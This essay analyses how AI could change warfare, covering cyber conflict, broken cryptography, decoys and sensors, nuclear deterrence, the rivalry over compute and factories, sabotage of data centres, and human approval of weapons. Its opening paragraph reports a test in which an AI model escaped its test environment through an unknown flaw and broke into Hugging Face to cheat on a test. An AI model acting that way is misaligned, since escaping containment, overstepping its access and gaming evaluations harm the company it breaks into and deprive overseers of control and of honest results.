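The test had three limits: OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The missing safeguards hardly matter for war, since a state would turn them off in its own cyber weapon. The missing security team matters a great deal, because five hours is a long time to move around a military network if another AI is looking for intruders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes an AI model that escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents.

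A military can also keep its most important computers physically disconnected from outside networks, which is called air-gapping. Weisiger says an AI would have no reliable way around this. That is probably right, but Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did get into a plant with no internet connection, probably on a removable drive. An air gap makes an attack slower and less certain, and the attacker often needs a person on the inside.

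RAND expects AI to help the defence in the long run. An attacker today needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of them. AI could change this by writing software with far fewer flaws, according to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND study.

A rough model shows how the advantage might shift between attacker and defender. Suppose a network's software contains 100 flaws. Each side's AI has the same chance of finding any particular flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses.

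| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An article on the American defence website War on the Rocks calls this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling" and finds it in many kinds of conflict where numbers grow. The table suggests that the defender has to be extremely thorough before it benefits much from the change.

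A lead in AI matters most in the middle of this process. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of them and the defender only half, about 50 stay open. If the attacker finds 99.99 per cent and the defender 99.9 per cent, the expected number left open is 0.1, although the attacker still has the better AI.

Real defenders have some advantages that the model leaves out, such as access to their own source code. But they also have limited budgets and old systems that nobody can repair quickly. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, warns that the best AI may become too expensive for a defender to run across its whole network, while an attacker can afford to aim it at one part. RAND adds that the defender's security AI itself becomes a target, and an enemy who takes it over may gain access to the whole network. The argument that defenders will have the advantage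 in the long run seems sound, but a war could start before then.

Breaking encryption is a separate problem from breaking into computer systems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, eight companies had supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).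 Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the announcement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so the public can't tell how much military traffic relies on them. A state that could break an enemy's codes might read or forge the enemy's orders without having to defeat the security of each computer separately. It would have good reason to keep this ability secret. Two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that one side may not be alone in knowing such a secret for long. Until the other side made the same discovery or changed its codes for another reason, though, it would go on trusting them.

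Fearon suggests protecting the most important messages with an old method, printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If the random key is as long as the message, kept secret and used only once, no advance in mathematics can reveal the text. The method is practical for a launch order, but impractical for video from ten thousand drones.

### Hiding against finding

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Lin (2025) cites this prediction in a review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by Edward Geist of RAND. That period has ended, and armies can still hide things. Geist thinks better computers will not change this, because sensor data may be unreliable or deliberately false, and because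 combining the data into one correct picture can take too much computation.

RAND's 2026 study reaches a similar conclusion, but Geist co-wrote it with Burdette, Heitzenrater and colleagues, so it is not independent support. The study predicts that both sides will use AI for deception. ScienceBlog describes "fog of war machines" that would direct swarms of decoys, move troops while no satellite is overhead, produce false radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks used the same term and suggested that an army could also add the telltale marks of a fake to its genuine signals, so that the enemy never learns what a real one looks like.

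The Chinese military is already preparing for this kind of contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's AI.

Confusing an enemy is easier than finding one because the finder has to explain all the sensor readings together, while the hider only has to add readings with more than one explanation. If each contact could be real or false, twenty contacts allow about a million combinations and forty allow about a trillion. A good program doesn't check them one at a time, but each inflatable tank the hider adds still doubles the number of combinations.

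RAND describes the difficulty in computer science terms, saying that combining sensor data is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of one NP-hard problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. "Fast" here means that the time needed grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

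If they are right, this rules out a method that is guaranteed to be fast in every case, but not one that is fast in nearly all the cases that come up. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, and delivery firms find good enough routes every day. Lin, who admires Geist's book, likewise argues that typical battlefield situations may be much easier than the worst ones, and that a nearly correct picture may be all a commander needs. Better algorithms could also reduce the time that hard cases take.

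Unlike a list of cities, an enemy can try to make the problem as hard as possible, but it may not succeed. Cryptographers spend their careers constructing hard problems, yet the December announcement concerned weaknesses that had been in the mathematics all along.

A better argument for the hider holds however much computing time the finder has. If a decoy gives off the same heat, radar echo and radio signals as a real missile launcher, no computer can use those readings to tell them apart. The finder then needs another kind of sensor, and the hider needs a decoy that fools that sensor too. Units that stay still or move rarely can keep up this deception more easily than an attacking army, which has to cross open ground. For that reason, Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders on land.

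### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

In its most ambitious form, the decisive-advantage argument is that AI could remove a rival's second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Lin cites several analysts who expect AI to make them more vulnerable still by combining data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile missiles. Fearon thinks a state that has arranged its forces sensibly can keep its second strike, even against superintelligence.

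The attacker's first difficulty is that a failed attack could lead to the loss of several of its cities. If its leader thinks that loss would be a thousand times as bad as victory would be good, a first strike is worth trying only if the chance of complete success is above about 99.9 per cent.

Suppose the defender has ten missile submarines at sea. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. If the chance for each submarine is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent overall, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each submarine, and it would have to hit them all at nearly the same time.

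These figures assume that each hunt succeeds or fails independently. If a new kind of sensor revealed either every submarine or none, extra submarines would not help the defender much. But the attacker would then be risking its cities on one system that it had never used in a real attack of this kind. The defender could also move its submarines. One suggestion that reached Fearon was to put American missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russian ones in Lake Baikal and Chinese ones in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

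Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines but cheaper to imitate. If a state hid 50 launchers among 450 decoys, an AI that identified 95 per cent of both correctly would miss two or three launchers and mistake 22 or 23 decoys for real ones. Destroying 47 of 50 launchers would be a major success in a conventional campaign, but after a disarming strike the remaining three could destroy three or more cities. The attacker could fire at all 500 targets instead, but the defender can probably build decoys for less than the attacker pays for missiles.

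**Missile defence.** A defence that stops 99 per cent of 200 incoming warheads still lets two through. Fearon considers perfect defence even harder than a perfect first strike, because the attacker's missiles can change course unpredictably, take unusual paths through space, and travel among decoys. Missiles aren't the only way to deliver nuclear weapons, either. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. If no missiles could get through, a desperate state might smuggle nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to hit airfields.

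**Command networks.** A cyberattack on the links between leaders and their nuclear forces might seem to avoid these problems, since the attacker wouldn't have to find a single submarine. But the weapons would survive, and engineers would start repairing the links. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before they finished. States can isolate these networks more strictly and use printed codes for launch orders. They can also plan for losing contact. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. (Some states might hand the launch decision to a machine instead, with dangers of its own.)

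Considering these methods one at a time makes the defender look a little safer than it is, because an attacker would combine them. Suppose a first strike destroys 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads, and missile defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining ten. The chance that none gets through is about 60 per cent, although neither the strike nor the defence would be close to sufficient alone. The attacker would still face a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Against a country with only 20 warheads, the same performance would leave about a 1 per cent chance that any got through, so such a combination threatens small arsenals more than large ones.

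Those percentages would be hard to believe even if an AI calculated them. The attack would involve thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. Fearon doesn't see how an AI could reliably estimate the probability of success. Lin observes that the defender is better placed to run tests, because it knows its own forces and can try out countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures are.

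Lin calls it absurd to think that nuclear states would let their forces become vulnerable without responding. In the past they answered missile defences with multiple warheads and decoys, and radar with jamming and low flying. But a century of military science in ten years, as in OpenAI's example, would leave them much less time to respond than the Cold War did, and Pruet and colleagues note that discoveries inside a data centre might be almost impossible to observe from outside. A state can deploy decoys and print codes quickly, but it can't replace a submarine fleet in six months. It might be vulnerable for a while without knowing it. But an attacker would need something like 99.9 per cent confidence that the state was vulnerable, which is much harder to reach than a correct judgement.

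That threshold holds only if the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who expects a nuclear attack within hours may accept much worse odds, because the same cities could be destroyed while waiting. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear has no technical basis.

### Wars that stop short of nuclear use

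Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do also fight over things that matter less to them than survival. An AI lead could matter much more in these wars. Fearon allows that if one side could find all the vulnerabilities in its own networks and also disable the enemy's command and targeting systems, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a time. Fearon did not know in 2025 whether this was realistic, but the British test makes it look more so.

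Even a partial effect could decide a battle. In the battle of 300 jets against 950 drones, the jets win if 51 drones are missing, and faulty software could ground that many. But if each side suspects that the other has got into its systems, neither can be sure that a complicated attack will work. Fearon thinks this could make both sides slightly less willing to start one.

A state that wins on the battlefield might still not get what it wanted. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the government it wanted in either country. Weisiger thinks people may resist an occupier more stubbornly if they believe enemy AI is producing the messages they hear.

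## Which resources matter once AI does the planning?

A state's supply of planners, engineers and codebreakers used to depend on its population and its schools. With advanced AI it depends mostly on compute, since one program can do the work of a million analysts if there are enough chips to run the copies. Turning the AI's designs into weapons still takes factories, energy, materials and either workers or robots. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, treats the rivalry over AI as an industrial competition for inputs such as compute and chip plants. The United States comes fairly close to being rich in chips but poor in factories, and China to the reverse.

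### What ten times the compute would buy

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask whether a nation with ten times the AI computing power of its adversary could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They leave the question open, but an estimate in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) allows a rough answer. A leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do AI research about 1.9 times as fast. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

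Those two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute would then make research a little over three times as fast. Research ten times as fast, the rate in OpenAI's submarine example, would take nearly a hundred times the compute. A state whose research runs three times as fast as its rival's gains two years on it each year, so it would need about a decade to open a twenty-year gap like the one Aschenbrenner saw in the 1991 Gulf War.

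That is too slow to settle a crisis, but fast enough to alarm a defence ministry. The rule is also unreliable because it extrapolates a long way from one rough estimate, and that estimate is for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Weapons research also needs sea trials and test firings, which more chips do little to speed up. On the other hand, AI research produces better AI researchers, so the ratio might not stay at three.

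Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a state can run. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute over China at about nine to one, which would mean nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other work (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total compute as one unit). If four American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14 to one. Parrack suggests that this would allow several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields.

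Compute is probably the resource that matters most in cyber defence, because the work needs little else. Its importance for military staff work is less clear. China probably has the equivalent of about two million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. If each could run five AI staff officers, China would have ten million of them. Both sides might have more planners than their armies could use. Spare compute would then be most valuable for work that can use almost any amount of it, such as research, searching code for flaws and simulating battles.

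A state also has to be able to use the compute. Five American companies own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and they use it mainly for business. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the delay between a government's decision to use computing for national purposes and when the capacity comes online. This delay could matter a great deal in a short war. For example, a state with nine units of compute that could redirect 5 per cent of it in the first week would have 0.45 units available, less than the 0.5 available to a rival that had one unit and could redirect half.

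### America's chips and China's factories

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) gives the same ratio, about seven to one. The gap is growing. The American share of new compute was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

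Chinese officials and experts sometimes give a much smaller gap. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the engineer Wu Hequan, who puts the United States at 46 per cent of global computing capacity and China at 21 per cent. Epoch's figures seem the better guide for running AI models, because Wu's presumably include ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

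China can't easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Smuggling has helped more. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

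War could change these shares quickly. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute in the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, roughly half of the world's AI compute is less than nine months old. If a blockade cut a state off from new chips while everyone else kept buying, its share of the total would therefore halve in about nine months. If fighting stopped production in Taiwan, each side would have only the chips it already had, which would preserve the American lead.

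The position in manufacturing is nearly the opposite. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. A US Navy intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships. A yard that builds bulk carriers can't switch to submarines in a few months, but it has the steel, cranes and welders that a long naval war would require.

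| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Shipbuilding capacity, 2023 estimate | Under 0.1 million tons | About 23 million tons |
| Drones per year | About 100,000 (combat only) | 8 to 15 million (all kinds) |

The Chinese drone figure comes from Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, and the American one from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a camera drone is not a weapon. But the war in Ukraine has shown that camera drones and armed drones differ little, and they use much the same motors, batteries and circuit boards.

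Energy may also favour China. The United States has more power available for data centres today, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* argues that China's larger energy base, central planning and control of key materials may put it in a better position to expand. AI could also make some materials matter less, because states with enough compute could use it to find substitutes. Pruet and colleagues give the earlier example of Germany, which depended on imported saltpetre for explosives until the Haber-Bosch process provided another source of nitrogen. Researchers are now using AI to look for substitutes for rare earths.

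### What wartime production looks like

Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned to make 7 million in 2026. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports President Zelensky's higher figure of 10 million a year, with plans for 20 million, but this is how many the factories could make with enough funding. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine set aside around 30 billion euros in 2026 to buy 9 million drones.

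That comes to about 3,300 euros each, roughly ten times the $300 to $400 that Just Security gives for an FPV drone, a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera. The money must be buying many larger machines as well. Much of the money comes from abroad. Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) attributes the industry's growth largely to European funding, so a list of Ukraine's military resources should include foreign funding.

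Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) quotes the head of Ukraine's armed forces as saying that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. This is one side's estimate of the other's plans, but Russian statistics also suggest rapid growth. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* cites official data showing that output of drones and related systems in April was 117 per cent higher than a year before, while tank production was nearing its limit. Long-range drones are much scarcer. Russia was making about 30,000 a year in 2025 and hoped to double that, according to Petriv's *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually, Plans to Double Output*.

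Ukraine's production of FPV drones grew from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, so peacetime output is a poor guide to what a country could produce in a long war, though a better one for a short war. If American output started at 100,000 a year and doubled annually, which is about Ukraine's recent pace, it would take more than six years to reach 8 million. A rich country could probably go faster, but it would need parts, and Ferguson notes that China dominates the industry that makes them.

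### How long a lead has to last

A state might have 100,000 drones and an AI that designs a better one. If its factories can make 5,000 of the new type each month and its rival will have an equally good design in six months, the state will have built 30,000 improved drones by then. It will own 130,000 drones, so the new type will make up 23 per cent of the force, ignoring losses. The average share over the six months will be lower, because the improved drones arrive gradually.

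Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Improved drones after six months | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a month from the start | 30,000 | 23% |
| Factories need three months to retool | 15,000 | 13% |
| Fleet loses a tenth of its drones each month | About 23,000 | 31% |
| Automated factories double output every two months | 70,000 | 41% |
| Improvement is software that old drones can run | All of them | 100% |

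The third row looks better than the first only because so many old drones are gone. The whole fleet has shrunk to about 77,000.

Software updates could make a short lead in AI valuable. If a new AI is better at recognising targets or coordinating a swarm, an army could improve its whole fleet overnight, provided its old drones have good enough chips. Ferguson observes that falling chip prices are making it practical to put capable AI in every drone. But an update can't add range, a bigger warhead or a heat sensor, and an army in a hurry may send a faulty update to every drone at once.

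How fast an army uses up its weapons matters too. At 7 million drones a year, Ukraine's factories would make 100,000 in about five days. Troops use up most of these within weeks, so the army has few old drones to replace, and a better design spreads as soon as the factories switch to it. A navy that keeps its submarines for forty years gains almost nothing from a six-month lead in submarine design. An AI lead should therefore help sooner in cheap, short-lived weapons, which China is also best placed to mass-produce.

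The state with better research can therefore end up with fewer of the weapons it invented than a rival that copies them. Suppose the state in the example keeps making 5,000 improved drones a month, and its rival copies the design after six months and makes 20,000 a month. The inventor has 30,000 when the copying starts, but the rival closes the gap by 15,000 a month, so it draws level in two months and then pulls ahead.

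Copying may take less than six months. Soldiers recover crashed drones and engineers take them apart, and Ferguson says product cycles in Ukraine last weeks. The AI can be copied too. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. But stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. A state that stole the best model but had a ninth of its rival's compute could run a ninth as many copies. This is another reason to think the lead in compute is sturdier than the lead in models.

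Estimates of how far China's models trail American ones are fairly consistent. Wang's essay puts American labs six to nine months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives up to nine months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives several months or more. Ferguson is the exception and thinks China is approaching parity. All of these assessments concern models that the public can use. American labs have stronger unreleased models, and it is harder to know what Chinese labs are holding back.

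The lead in compute is longer. If compute doubles every nine months, a ratio of seven to one equals a lead of a little over two years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps explain the difference. Export controls slow a whole industry more than they slow a single training run, because a determined lab can usually gather enough chips for one big project. China can therefore keep its best model close in quality and still be far behind in how widely it can use that model.

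### Inventing AI and getting armies to use it

Some analysts think this attention to leads of a few months is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the states that spread new technologies most widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented them. Many of the security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed similarly named adoption by armed forces as the decisive factor in AI. Pruet and colleagues compare the present with the early days of electricity, when factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little until they rearranged the whole factory.

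A state can invent a useful military AI before its rival and still put it into service later. Suppose it invents the AI six months earlier, but its armed forces take eighteen months to test it, buy it and retrain their staffs. If the rival's forces take nine months, the rival will have its own AI in service three months earlier.

Ferguson argues that the ability to push changes past resistant armed services and contractors is perhaps the most important source of power in an age of AI and drones, ahead of the AI itself. The main evidence is the US war on Iran. The US fought with the world's best AI but, in Ferguson's judgment, lost because its forces had too few drones and too many expensive crewed weapons. One war is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as Ferguson also calls the war a stalemate. The argument also assumes that tens of thousands of drones a day would have kept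 the Strait of Hormuz open, which no one has tried.

Ferguson also counts combat data as a resource. An AI learns to spot camouflaged vehicles from pictures of them, preferably pictures of vehicles that an enemy was really trying to hide. Ukraine has more combat data than anyone. China has not fought a war since 1979, so it must rely on exercises, simulations and whatever data it can get from Russia, Iran or hacking. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that British companies will get access to Ukrainian battlefield data for AI drone swarms. Simulation may eventually fill much of the gap, but until then rich countries at peace can't produce the data that a poor country gets from fighting.

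If adoption matters most, smaller states might do well. Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and the spread of AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its adversaries, and helping smaller states and armed groups to "punch above their weight". Ferguson calls it a dangerous illusion that drone warfare inherently favours smaller countries. Ferguson expects huge drone forces, controlled by AI models in massive data centres, to displace improvised ones, much as a few giant firms took over the early internet. They may both be right about different periods. Small states can adopt quickly while the useful systems are cheap drones and downloadable models, but they will struggle if winning comes to require massive data centres.

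The case for putting adoption ahead of invention is strongest when AI improves gradually, because a state that invents first but adopts slowly then loses more from the delay than it gains from its lead. If one new model were vastly better than the last, a rival that had perfectly adopted the old one might gain little from having done so. Better AI may also speed up its own adoption by rewriting old software and training the people who use it, although legislators would still have to approve defence budgets.

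### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

Whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt also affects whether war happens at all. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to stay roughly level, and the laggard can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI first. If the benefits come gradually, the laggard has little reason to attack, since it would lose more from a war than from being second. If the next advance could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the laggard may see attacking as self-defence.

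Suppose, for illustration, that total defeat would be a loss of 100 for the laggard, and that retaliation for attacking the leader's data centres would be a loss of 30. If a gradual lead would mean a loss of only 10, the laggard waits. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that the leader is about to dominate it completely, waiting has an expected loss of 60, so an attack that was certain to work would be better. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of working, its expected loss is 30 plus half of 60, or 60, the same as waiting. The decision therefore depends on how likely the laggard thinks it is that the leader will dominate it and that an attack would work, and it must estimate both without having seen the leader's model or tried the attack.

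Pruet and colleagues mention an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as hacking. Of the three cases, this seems the most likely in the near future. A jump in cyber ability could make a rival fear for its command networks even if the leader's AI were ordinary at everything else.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think this fear could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed that states treat any rival's rush to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and make clear that they would sabotage it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the sabotage as cyberattacks on AI data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing infrastructure and power plants behind them. Since every great power could do this to the others, none would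 start the rush. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In the proposal's favour, large data centres are hard to hide, and the power lines and cooling they need are easier to hit than the centres themselves. Data centres are already targets in an ordinary war. Powers's newspaper, the Kyiv Independent, said in 2026 that a third data centre owned by the Russian technology company Yandex had shut down after a reported drone attack.

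But a single act of sabotage would probably not delay the leader for long. If the leader's compute was doubling every nine months and an attack destroyed half of it, new deliveries would restore the old total in about five months, as long as the suppliers and power stations survived. Copies of the models and the research would probably survive too. To hold the leader back for years, the laggard would have to attack repeatedly or destroy the chip factories. Either would start to resemble a full-scale war between nuclear powers, so a government might well doubt that its rival would go through with it.

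Knowing when to act is also a problem. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one training a better coding assistant. If the threshold for attack is vague, the leader may cross it by accident or the laggard may attack without good reason, but if it is precise, the leader can stop just short of it. Moving chips underground to protect them could also look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence.

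The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes another flaw in the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence works because striking first doesn't save a state from retaliation. But if the first state to build a much more powerful AI wins everything, each side has a reason to hurry, and may switch on a system it knows is unsafe rather than let the other be first. Threats of sabotage might make this worse by giving the leading state a reason to finish before its rival can carry them out.

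*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to building peace on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Restraint and assurance have the same problem as the threats, because each state has to believe what the other says about its data centres. Resilience avoids this problem, because a state can patch its networks, disperse its forces and protect its second-strike capability without anyone's agreement. If those measures cut the laggard's chance of total defeat from 60 per cent to 25, its expected loss from waiting in the example above would be 25, less than the 30 it would lose even from an attack that was certain to succeed.

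## What does a force lose when people direct its weapons?

A state with better AI and more drones than its enemy can lose part of that advantage by making its weapons wait for human approval. Each approval takes time, requires a link between the weapon and the person who approves, and keeps that person from approving anything else meanwhile. The resulting losses vary so much from one kind of fighting to another that no single figure for what a force loses would mean much.

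### Boyd's cycle and hyperwar

The argument that faster decisions win wars usually starts with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential theorist in the 1970s (not the Boyd who co-wrote *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*). Boyd described combat as a contest in which each side repeats four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means using training, experience and expectations to make sense of observations. The cycle is often called the OODA loop. Boyd drew on the air war over Korea, where American F-86s did well against MiG-15s even though the MiGs could climb faster. F-86 pilots had a wider view and lighter controls, so they could see a change and respond to it sooner.

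Boyd's theory emphasizes speed relative to the enemy. If one headquarters takes 10 minutes to complete the cycle and the other takes 30, the faster one can move its forces three times before the slower one has issued an order. That order then responds to a situation that no longer exists. After a few cycles, the slower side's commanders may be acting on a mostly false picture of the battle.

The retired American general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain applied this idea to AI in 2017, calling the result "hyperwar". In a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they attribute its speed almost equally to AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports command decisions, and say that autonomous weapons alone do not define it. Scharre's *Hyperwar* quotes a Chinese military scholar, Chen Hanghui, who expects a "singularity" at which people can no longer follow the battle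 and must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre considers that unlikely in the near or medium term.

An army could gain most of the speed and still have a person approve each attack, if most of the speed comes from analysis and planning. One example is the hunt for a missile launcher parked under trees. The times below are invented, except for the 19 minutes of planning, which matches a US Air Force experiment.

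| Step | People do everything | AI analyses and plans, a person approves | No person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a sensor to pass over | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| Analyse the images | 30 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Plan the attack | 19 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Approve it | 1 min | 1 min | 0 |
| Fly to the target | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Total | 110 min | 63 min | 62 min |

AI saves 47 minutes here, and removing the person saves one more minute. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on travel and waiting for information, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Faster thinking also doesn't help a battery that has run out of missiles and is waiting for more.

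The delay for human approval matters far more when a fight lasts seconds. A missile that flies at one kilometre per second and comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship arrives in 20 seconds. An officer who needs 30 seconds to approve defensive fire will lose the ship, so navies let guns like the Phalanx fire automatically. Scharre calls this advantage in speed AI's "gunslinger advantage" and expects armed forces to automate wherever a split second decides who survives.

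### Three hundred drones in two minutes

An air attack can also involve too many targets for people to handle. Suppose 300 drones will reach an air base in two minutes, and 20 operators control its defences. Each operator needs 30 seconds to look at a target and approve an attack on it. Each can therefore approve four attacks before the drones arrive, so together they can approve attacks on 80 drones but not on the other 220. To approve attacks on all 300, the base would need 75 operators, seven and a half minutes' warning, or operators who could decide in eight seconds.

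If one officer instead spends the first 30 seconds authorising the defences to attack every drone within five kilometres for the next ten minutes, 90 seconds remain for firing. If the base has 40 launchers and each can fire at a new target every ten seconds, they can fire 360 interceptors in that time. That is enough to fire once at every drone and leaves 60 for second shots. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, about 48 drones still get through, compared with at least 220 when operators approve each attack separately.

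The officer spends as long on the whole raid as an operator would have spent on one drone. But this only helps if the launchers have interceptors to fire. With 80 in stock, the base can attack 80 drones under either arrangement, and human approval doesn't reduce that number.

The base gives up having a person look at each target. That may not matter much on an empty sea, but it matters more near a city, where one of the contacts might be an air ambulance. The 20 operators could still watch and veto while the launchers fire. They would have time to check only 80 of the 300 contacts, but they could pick the 80 that look least like attack drones. That seems a better use of their time than approving obvious targets one by one.

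Individual approval is easier for attackers because they choose when to begin. In the hour before a raid on fixed targets, the same 20 operators could approve 2,400 attacks. Individual approval therefore most hinders forces that are defending against a sudden mass attack or hunting targets that appear without warning.

### Trials against pilots and planners

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a tournament in which AI programs from eight teams fought simulated F-16 dogfights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The fights allowed only guns, and the program always received its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real fight has to work out. It also often made head-on gun attacks, which American training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

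DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to take over, but DARPA did not say who won, so the five-nil score is still only a simulator result.

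Neither trial tested the effect of requiring human approval. The AI flew the aircraft against an opponent that people had already chosen. An air force could do the same in war by having a pilot pick the enemy aircraft and software do the flying. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against having people fly the aircraft than against having people direct it.

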